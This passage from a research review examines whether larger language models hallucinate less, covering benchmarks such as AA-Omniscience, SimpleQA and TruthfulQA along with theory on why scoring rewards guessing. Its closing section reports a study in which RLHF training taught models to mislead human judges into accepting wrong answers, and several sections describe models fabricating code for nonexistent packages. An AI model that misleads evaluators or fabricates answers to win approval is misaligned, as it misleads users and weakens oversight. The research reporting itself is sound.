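Most of the remaining errors came from random word choice, and greedy decoding reduced the error rate to about 1.5%. However, it also made the model name fewer of the right answers when a question had several, such as who wrote a paper.

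Three results limit what size can do here:

- With ten times as many facts, models of the same size fabricated more. Ordinary text usually has the opposite effect on a model's overall prediction score, probably because it repeats facts and patterns.
- On facts missing from the training data, no model of any size fabricated less than 50% of the time.
- Reaching low rates took 20 or more epochs, and training for that long eventually made answers about unseen facts worse.

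To reduce the error rate on facts seen in training to 5%, Hron and colleagues needed a model about ten times as large as the standard rule for allocating computation gives for that amount of text, and so about ten times the computation. Real training text repeats common facts many times, which reduces the computation needed to learn those facts but not rare ones.

### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

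Hron and colleagues also trained detectors, models that judge whether an answer is fabricated. Larger detectors did better, but detectors scored worse as the answering model became larger and better trained. The researchers concluded that a stronger model's fabrications are harder to detect.

The score they used combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. They state that the score doesn't depend on how often the answering model errs, but precision does. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 94% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are wrong, just 46% of its flags are correct, because there are many more right answers to flag by mistake.

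The decline may therefore come partly from the larger models making fewer errors, and the experiment doesn't establish that each error is harder to detect. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven mix of right and wrong answers strongly affected the detectors, and they acknowledge not correcting for it. Either way, a larger share of the warnings users see about a good model will be false alarms.

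### Why pretraining produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, proves a link between writing true statements and recognizing them. The proof starts from a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are picked at random from a set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible false statements. Any language model can be scored on the test by counting a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the size of that set.

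The argument then has two parts:

1. A false statement that passes as valid makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's rate of false statements as it does to the error rate on the test.
2. When the model rejects true statements, the probability they should have had must go elsewhere. If the model is calibrated, meaning here that it gives the statements above the cut-off about the same total probability as the training text does, the missing probability goes to statements below the cut-off. The true ones among these can absorb very little, because there are few of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. False statements get the rest.

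Together, these give

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the model's rate of false statements, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If the model misjudges 10% of the test items, at least about 20% of what it writes is false, less the two corrections. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, since a model that is off in this way could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities.

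### The bound from facts seen once

Birthdays are the clearest case because no pattern predicts them. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that, in a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model can't know those. The theorem doesn't mean that a model must be wrong about facts it saw only once.

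For arbitrary facts like these, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here sr is the share of the $N$ training statements whose subject appears only once, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

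That summary is accurate only for large collections. With a billion birthday statements and perfect calibration, the corrections are 0.5 percentage points each and the lower bound is 19%. With a million statements, the last correction alone is 11.8 points and the lower bound drops to about 7.7%.

This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model can store more of the facts in its training text, but not facts that the text lacks. Size can help with a different source of error, which Kalai and colleagues call "poor models", where the training text contains a pattern that the model can't represent. In their example, though, the improvement came from reasoning. Asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly found one.

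The theorem assumes training text without errors, so real models could do worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which defines a true statement as one that could occur in the kind of text used for training. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by separating true statements from false ones at the outset.

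### Why scoring rewards guessing

The bound applies to pretrained models. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", which breaks the calibration that the proof requires. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining in this way. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way.

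They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 and should abstain.

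Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows apply their penalty to the published percentages:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, threshold 50% | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, threshold 75% | −56 | −201 |

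o4-mini leads slightly on accuracy but has nearly three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, both models would have scored better by abstaining on everything. That comparison is a little harsh, because the questions didn't mention a penalty and the models couldn't adjust to it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, added an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Stating the scoring rules in the question can reverse that incentive.

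### Can a small model know its limits?

Kalai and colleagues argue that small models can avoid hallucination too. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer. They add that a model needs much less computation to judge its confidence than to be accurate. In principle, a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" for every other question.

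The argument shows that a model doesn't need to be very large to admit when it doesn't know something, but not that small models do this in practice. The Māori example comes without test results. Even a small model usually has some knowledge of a subject, so it has to make the same difficult judgement as a large one about whether it knows enough to answer. A small model that abstains whenever it should may also provide little background knowledge.

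### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has drawn several kinds of criticism. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring can help only if a model has some representation of what it knows and doesn't know. On this view, incentives can change how a model behaves but can't connect its words to facts. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are right, which suggests that training has at least some signal to use.

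Researchers also disagree about whether some hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that scoring makes the problem worse, but argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee a baseline rate. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always abstain. Much of this dispute depends on whether a model may abstain, since one that has to answer every question will sometimes be wrong.

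The evidence that incentives are a cause is also indirect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't measure them separately. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. A model can recall about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs, so a difference in behaviour would be easier to attribute to incentives.

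The theory is also less suited to long background texts than to single questions. It counts a biography with one false detail as an error, the same as a biography with ten, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for such texts.

### Facts that are stored but not produced

Storage capacity sets an upper limit on what a model can recall, and models often fall short of it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write 1,000 answers to each question, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranked higher.

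They ranked the answers in two ways. External methods used only the probabilities the model gives to words, including the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to recognize right answers from the model's internal activity.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The model never generated the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Probability ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 3 of 8 pairs, while the probe did so in all 8 and ranked "Volvo Buses" highest.

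On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best external method, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model gave it a probability below 1% and produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is hard to exploit. Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers to the list, but those answers aren't available in real use. The study didn't test larger models, so it can't show whether size narrows the gap.

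Calderon and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models had a greater share of errors involving facts they had stored but couldn't recall. Even with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 11–12% of the facts in the test. Reasoning recovered at most a fifth of the facts that models hadn't stored, a much smaller share than for stored facts, which suggests that it mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

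Models may fail on rare facts partly because these facts tend to appear in few wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model that sees each biography in only one wording can memorize the text and still fail almost every question about it, even after extra training on answering questions. Rewording the training text in several ways could help with rare facts where adding parameters would not. In the biography experiments, this rewording didn't reduce the number of facts a model could hold.

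## Whether models decline or answer falsely when they do not know

A model that doesn't know a fact can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Whether it declines depends on its tendency to guess as well as its knowledge, and many tests don't measure the two separately. For example, the NVIDIA dialogue prompts pushed every model to state something, and exact match scores both refusals and false answers as zero. Tests that count refusals separately show that larger models usually know more, but size doesn't reliably predict how often a model guesses.

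### How AA-Omniscience counts refusals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure knowledge and guessing together. Jackson and colleagues had a program write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The program reworded or dropped questions that were ambiguous or that only a reader of one particular text could answer. The researchers tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

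The models have no search tool. Their prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A grader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the answers into four groups. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in these groups, the three scores are

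$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when a model's confidence is above 50%, the lowest of the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues discuss. A partially correct answer neither raises nor lowers the score, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by being vague.

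### GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku at launch

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero. The table shows two of those three and two other models. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. For example, GPT-5 (high), which is GPT-5 set to reason at length, answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions.

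| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy and gave more than twice as many right answers as Haiku, but Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate and a better net score than GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as a model with less knowledge and more reliability. It made fewer false statements because it gave fewer answers, not because those answers were more trustworthy. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's.

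Haiku probably declined mainly on questions it would have got wrong, though, rather than at random. The lowest share of questions that any model attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to only 38%, so it was almost certainly the model at 42%. If it had declined at random, it would have done equally well on the questions it skipped, and its accuracy with no refusals would have been about 38%, almost the same as GPT-5's. That is implausible for what is presumably the smallest model in its family.

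The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives no more false answers than before. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered falsely on 30 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. If a larger version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first one declined, it gets 60 right, still gets 30 wrong and declines 10, so its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and it can make a more knowledgeable model look worse even if users would see the same number of false statements.

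### How a one-billion-parameter model scored 1%

By about September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Jackson and colleagues had recorded on the original questions was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has roughly one billion parameters. The next lowest rates were 12% and 13%, from models whose names indicate 3 billion and 39 billion parameters. The most accurate model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which together imply a hallucination rate of about 73%.

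A model this small can reach a 1% hallucination rate only by declining nearly every question it can't answer (or by giving many partially correct answers, which is unlikely). Suppose it answers 3 of 100 questions correctly, gets 1 wrong and declines 96. Its hallucination rate is 1 out of the 97 questions it didn't answer correctly, and its net score is 2. That score would have beaten GPT-5 and most other models at launch, even though the model declined almost every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the net score. A model that declined everything would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36.

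The result confirms that a small model can avoid false answers, as Kalai and colleagues argued in theory, but it doesn't show that the model can judge what it knows. A model that knew very little would have the same hallucination rate whether it declined by habit or because it recognized its own ignorance. To tell which, one would have to make the model answer every question and check whether it had previously declined the ones it got wrong.

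### The leaderboard in November 2026

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one because the easy questions are gone.

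The table shows version 1.1 results from early November, taken from the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures with "about" or "at most" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
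| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | at most 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions wrongly, which is its accuracy minus its net score. It failed to answer 32% of the questions correctly, and in 69% of those cases it gave a wrong answer rather than declining. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-highest net score, at 48. With 3,000 questions, each net score has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is solid, but the order of the two Claude models is uncertain.

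Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. It gave about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a false answer does half as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are almost level, with about 56 points per 100 questions for Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for Fable 5.1. If it does less harm than that, Fable 5.1 is better.

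Newer models have since joined the leaderboard. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy, with Astra second.

The ranking of developers by hallucination rate changed substantially in a year. In Jackson and colleagues' November 2025 results, Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate more than three times Haiku's, or roughly 80% or higher. A year later, Google's models had the two lowest rates. The questions had changed, but a drop from around 80% to 11% or less is too large for the new questions alone to explain. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so size can't be ruled out as a cause. A change in how Google trains its models to handle uncertainty is more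 likely, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's leading models changed in the same way.

Anthropic's figures also show why the rate can mislead. Between Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025 and Fable 5.1 in 2026, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 22%, because Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly. The rate nevertheless rose from 48% to about 69%.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate by size

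Model size is reliably known only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Artificial Analysis plots these models' accuracy, hallucination rate and net score against their total parameters. In the original results, larger open models tended to be more accurate, and Jackson and colleagues found Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 ahead of smaller ones. Net score didn't follow size in the same way. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because it had a comparatively low hallucination rate of 51%.

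Some small models also guess when they should decline. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku in the original results but guessed much more often. General ability was no better a guide than size. Llama 3.1 had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, although both did better on a broad set of other tests.

### SimpleQA and its successor

An older benchmark, SimpleQA, shows how differently two developers' models can behave as they get larger. Jason Wei, Nguyen Karina and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's own models was wrong. These were some of the first results:

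| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% |

In both families, the largest model answered more questions correctly, and a larger share of the answers it gave were correct. But Claude 3 Opus gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Haiku, while GPT-4o gave a third fewer than GPT-4o mini. The small Claude models declined three-quarters of the questions, so Opus could attempt many more and give more wrong answers. GPT-4o mini hardly ever declined, so GPT-4o's additional correct answers replaced wrong ones. Whether a larger model gives more wrong answers can therefore depend on how often the smaller one declined to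 answer.

The OpenAI researchers also asked models to state how confident they were in their answers. The larger models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than the smaller models' did, but all the models were overconfident. Larger models may therefore have better information about what they know, even if they don't use it to decide when to decline.

SimpleQA's main score combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $t$ is the share attempted, the score is

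$$F = \frac{2c}{1+t}$$

An extra guess raises this score if its chance of being right is above $F/2$. For example, a model that scores 40% gains by guessing whenever the guess has more than a 20% chance of being right. This score therefore discourages guessing much less than AA-Omniscience's net score does.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google made *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a smaller version of SimpleQA, because the original had some wrong reference answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics. Of the models they tested on it, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest $F$ score, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models that guessed most on AA-Omniscience, which shows how little the $F$ score penalizes guessing.

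### Do reasoning models guess more?

Models that reason before answering can recall more facts, but reasoning doesn't consistently make them better at declining when they don't know the answer. In the original SimpleQA results, OpenAI's first reasoning models declined more often than its other models. o1-mini declined to answer 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini, and the two models gave correct answers about equally often.

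OpenAI's next reasoning models guessed more. The company's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Right | False answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. o4-mini, a smaller model, had less knowledge than o1 and made three times as many false claims. OpenAI expected smaller models to have less knowledge, but the difference between o1 and o3 suggests that training also matters.

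*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer, for example because they lack necessary information or rest on a false assumption. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and increasing their size helped little. The questions in AA-Omniscience, by contrast, all have an answer that somebody could know. A model may fail on AbstentionBench because it has learned to treat every mathematics problem as solvable, rather than because it misjudges which facts it has memorized.

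The results from 2026 show that reasoning models don't necessarily guess when they don't know the answer. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had low hallucination rates at "high" reasoning effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had rates of 55% to 59% at the maximum setting. Since all four models reason, reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

### Popular falsehoods

The best-known evidence against the claim that larger models are more accurate comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-3, for example, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis, a popular belief without good evidence. The best model tested, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

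The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was truthful 17% less often than a related model with 125 million. Pretraining rewards likely text, and people often write down popular myths, so a model that predicts text better may repeat those myths more reliably. Lin and colleagues call these errors imitative falsehoods. They occur because the model has learned a false statement well, rather than because it lacks knowledge and guesses.

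Two features of the test limit what it shows about model size. First, the researchers wrote 437 of the questions by trying drafts on the largest GPT-3 and dropping most that it answered correctly. This biases the test against GPT-3 in particular, although other model families showed the same trend. Second, an answer such as "I have no comment" is scored as truthful. Small models more often gave replies with little content, which are unlikely to be false, so part of the decline in truthfulness with size came from larger models giving more informative answers. When Lin and colleagues put ordinary trivia questions in the same form, larger models did better, so the decline applied to misconceptions and not to facts in general.

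Later models mostly showed the opposite trend. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta reported the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative:

| Llama 2 model | Pretrained only | Trained for chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 42% | 62% |
| 70 billion | 50% | 64% |

This score gives no credit for evasive answers, so it doesn't directly contradict the original finding. But it measures what matters for generated knowledge, and it improved with size in both columns. The 7-billion-parameter chat model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model, so the extra training for chat helped more than a tenfold increase in size.

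The TruthfulQA questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned the answers from their training text. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids repeating popular myths outside the test.

### Fewer evasive answers and more wrong ones

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made a broader case against increasing model size in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and converting information between formats. They classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

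Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers and far fewer avoidant ones, but wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones. Among answers that were not correct, the share that were wrong rose as developers enlarged and refined their models. This measure is similar to the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. Models still made errors even on easy questions, so users couldn't identify a level of difficulty below which a model was safe to trust.

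The result fits the comparison of Claude 3 Haiku and Opus, but it is weaker evidence that larger models are less honest. Avoidant answers included unrelated text as well as admissions of ignorance, and a model that has only been pretrained may produce such text instead of addressing the question. These replies avoid errors only by accident. When instruction training teaches the model to address the question, they disappear and some become wrong answers, even though the model has not lost an ability to recognize its limits.

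The study also does not isolate the effect of size, because the most advanced GPT models were larger than the early ones but also had different training data and much more instruction training. All the models it tested date from 2023 or earlier. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show that the trend was not inevitable.

### Requests that cannot be met

When a model wrongly answers a question with a known answer, it is unclear whether it misremembered or guessed. Programming allows a cleaner test because some requests are impossible to fulfil. On HalluHard's programming questions, larger models invented packages and function calls less often. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) instead put the invented item in the request and checked whether the model objected.

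The test set contains 270 impossible requests, all written by hand. Some asked for something that theory rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package, file or feature that doesn't exist. The test also included 91 similar tasks that do have a solution, to catch models that refuse everything. Seventeen open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters answered every request. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note that explained why each request was impossible, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

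One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, answered as if the package were real, giving an installation command, examples, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models made the same mistake. Such an answer can be dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name.

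Across all models, 54% of the answers to impossible requests contained fabricated code and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest dealt with the problem without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The table shows the share of answers with fabricated code by model size:

| Type of request | Up to 7 billion | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 49% | 32% |
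| Plausible but nonexistent item | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Misspelled names and similar | 34% | 10% | 13% |

Larger models were much better at recognizing when something is theoretically impossible, but only somewhat better at recognizing that a package doesn't exist. The correlation between model size and fabrication was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for nonexistent packages, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

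The difference makes sense given how models learn. Textbooks and websites explain many times that certain problems have no solution, so a larger model can store that fact. Hardly any text states that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. To detect this, a model must have learned the real packages so well that having no memory of a name is evidence that the package doesn't exist, but it would also have no memory of a real package that is obscure. Models detected misspelled names far more easily, since the correct spelling is in their training text.

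Newer training may explain part of the improvement with size, because all four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026. Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters with their values rounded to 4 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li found can reduce the knowledge a model holds.

Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems, and they show that larger models fabricate less in some families but not in others. Dasu and colleagues consider OpenAI's gpt-oss models the cleanest pair. Both fabricated code on 46% of the impossible requests, although one has 21 billion parameters and the other 117 billion. Alibaba's two Qwen2.5-Coder models are an equally good pair, because both came out in 2024 and ran at the same precision. The fabrication rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters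 to 37% at 32 billion, and the refusal rate rose from 18% to 48%.

A general tendency to refuse can't explain the differences between models. Only one of their 1,547 answers to solvable tasks was a wrongful refusal, and the models that fabricated more on impossible requests also tended to fabricate more on solvable ones. Reasoning didn't guarantee that a model would refuse impossible requests. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek fabricated code on 68% of them, nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model of the same size.

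MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate and was the only model that did much better on nonexistent items, fabricating code on 31% of those requests. But on 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that had a solution, it spent its entire text allowance on reasoning and never answered. When the researchers allowed eight times as much text, it still failed to answer five of them.

In 19% of the fabricated answers, the model warned that the item might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but still wrote the code. This happened in 29% of the fabrications by the three best models, but only 4% of those by two of the oldest. These shares are approximate, because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time. If they are roughly right, better models often have the information needed to refuse but answer anyway.

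The fabrication rate also varied with the wording of the request. Models fabricated code on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between tasks could explain part of that gap, although the wordings ranked in the same order by fabrication rate after the researchers adjusted for the type of task.

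## Errors that raters and users fail to notice

Some of the best evidence in favour of larger models comes from human raters, and researchers use human judgments to test automatic checkers. But people overlook many false statements, especially confidently worded ones. If larger models write more convincingly as well as more correctly, raters will overestimate their accuracy.

### Confident wording hides errors

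Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured this bias by changing the tone of the text. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of texts with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

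| Instruction | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive texts, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious texts. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in the assertive texts, compared with 57% in the cautious texts.

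The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 texts per instruction, so 24.6% would be 14 texts out of 57 and 12.5% would be 6 out of 48. Chance could produce that difference, so it is unclear whether the assertive instruction made the models less accurate. The gap between workers and researchers on assertive texts is far too wide to be due to chance, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

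The form included instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of texts, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading both texts and checking them for seven kinds of error.

In an earlier round of the study, some of the 900 texts answered a different request from the one shown. Workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though being off topic does not make a statement less true. Relevance can therefore affect ratings of correctness. The NVIDIA dialogue study reduced this risk by having people rate relevance and correctness in separate tasks.

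Other workers in that round gave each text one overall score. Refusing a request lowered this score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Training a model to earn high overall scores would therefore discourage refusals more than false statements.

In the second round, workers found factual errors in 5.2% of the texts from Cohere's 6-billion-parameter model and 3.7% of those from its 52-billion-parameter model. With 300 texts from each, that is a difference of four or five texts, which chance could easily produce. It is also small compared with the 16-point gap between workers and researchers on texts written without a special instruction, so we can't tell from these ratings which model was more accurate.

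### Models trained to win approval

Developers commonly refine models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If people approve of convincing falsehoods, this training rewards the model for producing them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about a long passage and argue for its choice. One version learned from judgements of similar arguments, and another from the general preferences of chatbot users. They also trained a different 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, and rewarded it for passing two simple tests because a pilot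 study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The judges had three minutes per argument and ten per program.

| Task and training | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
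| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
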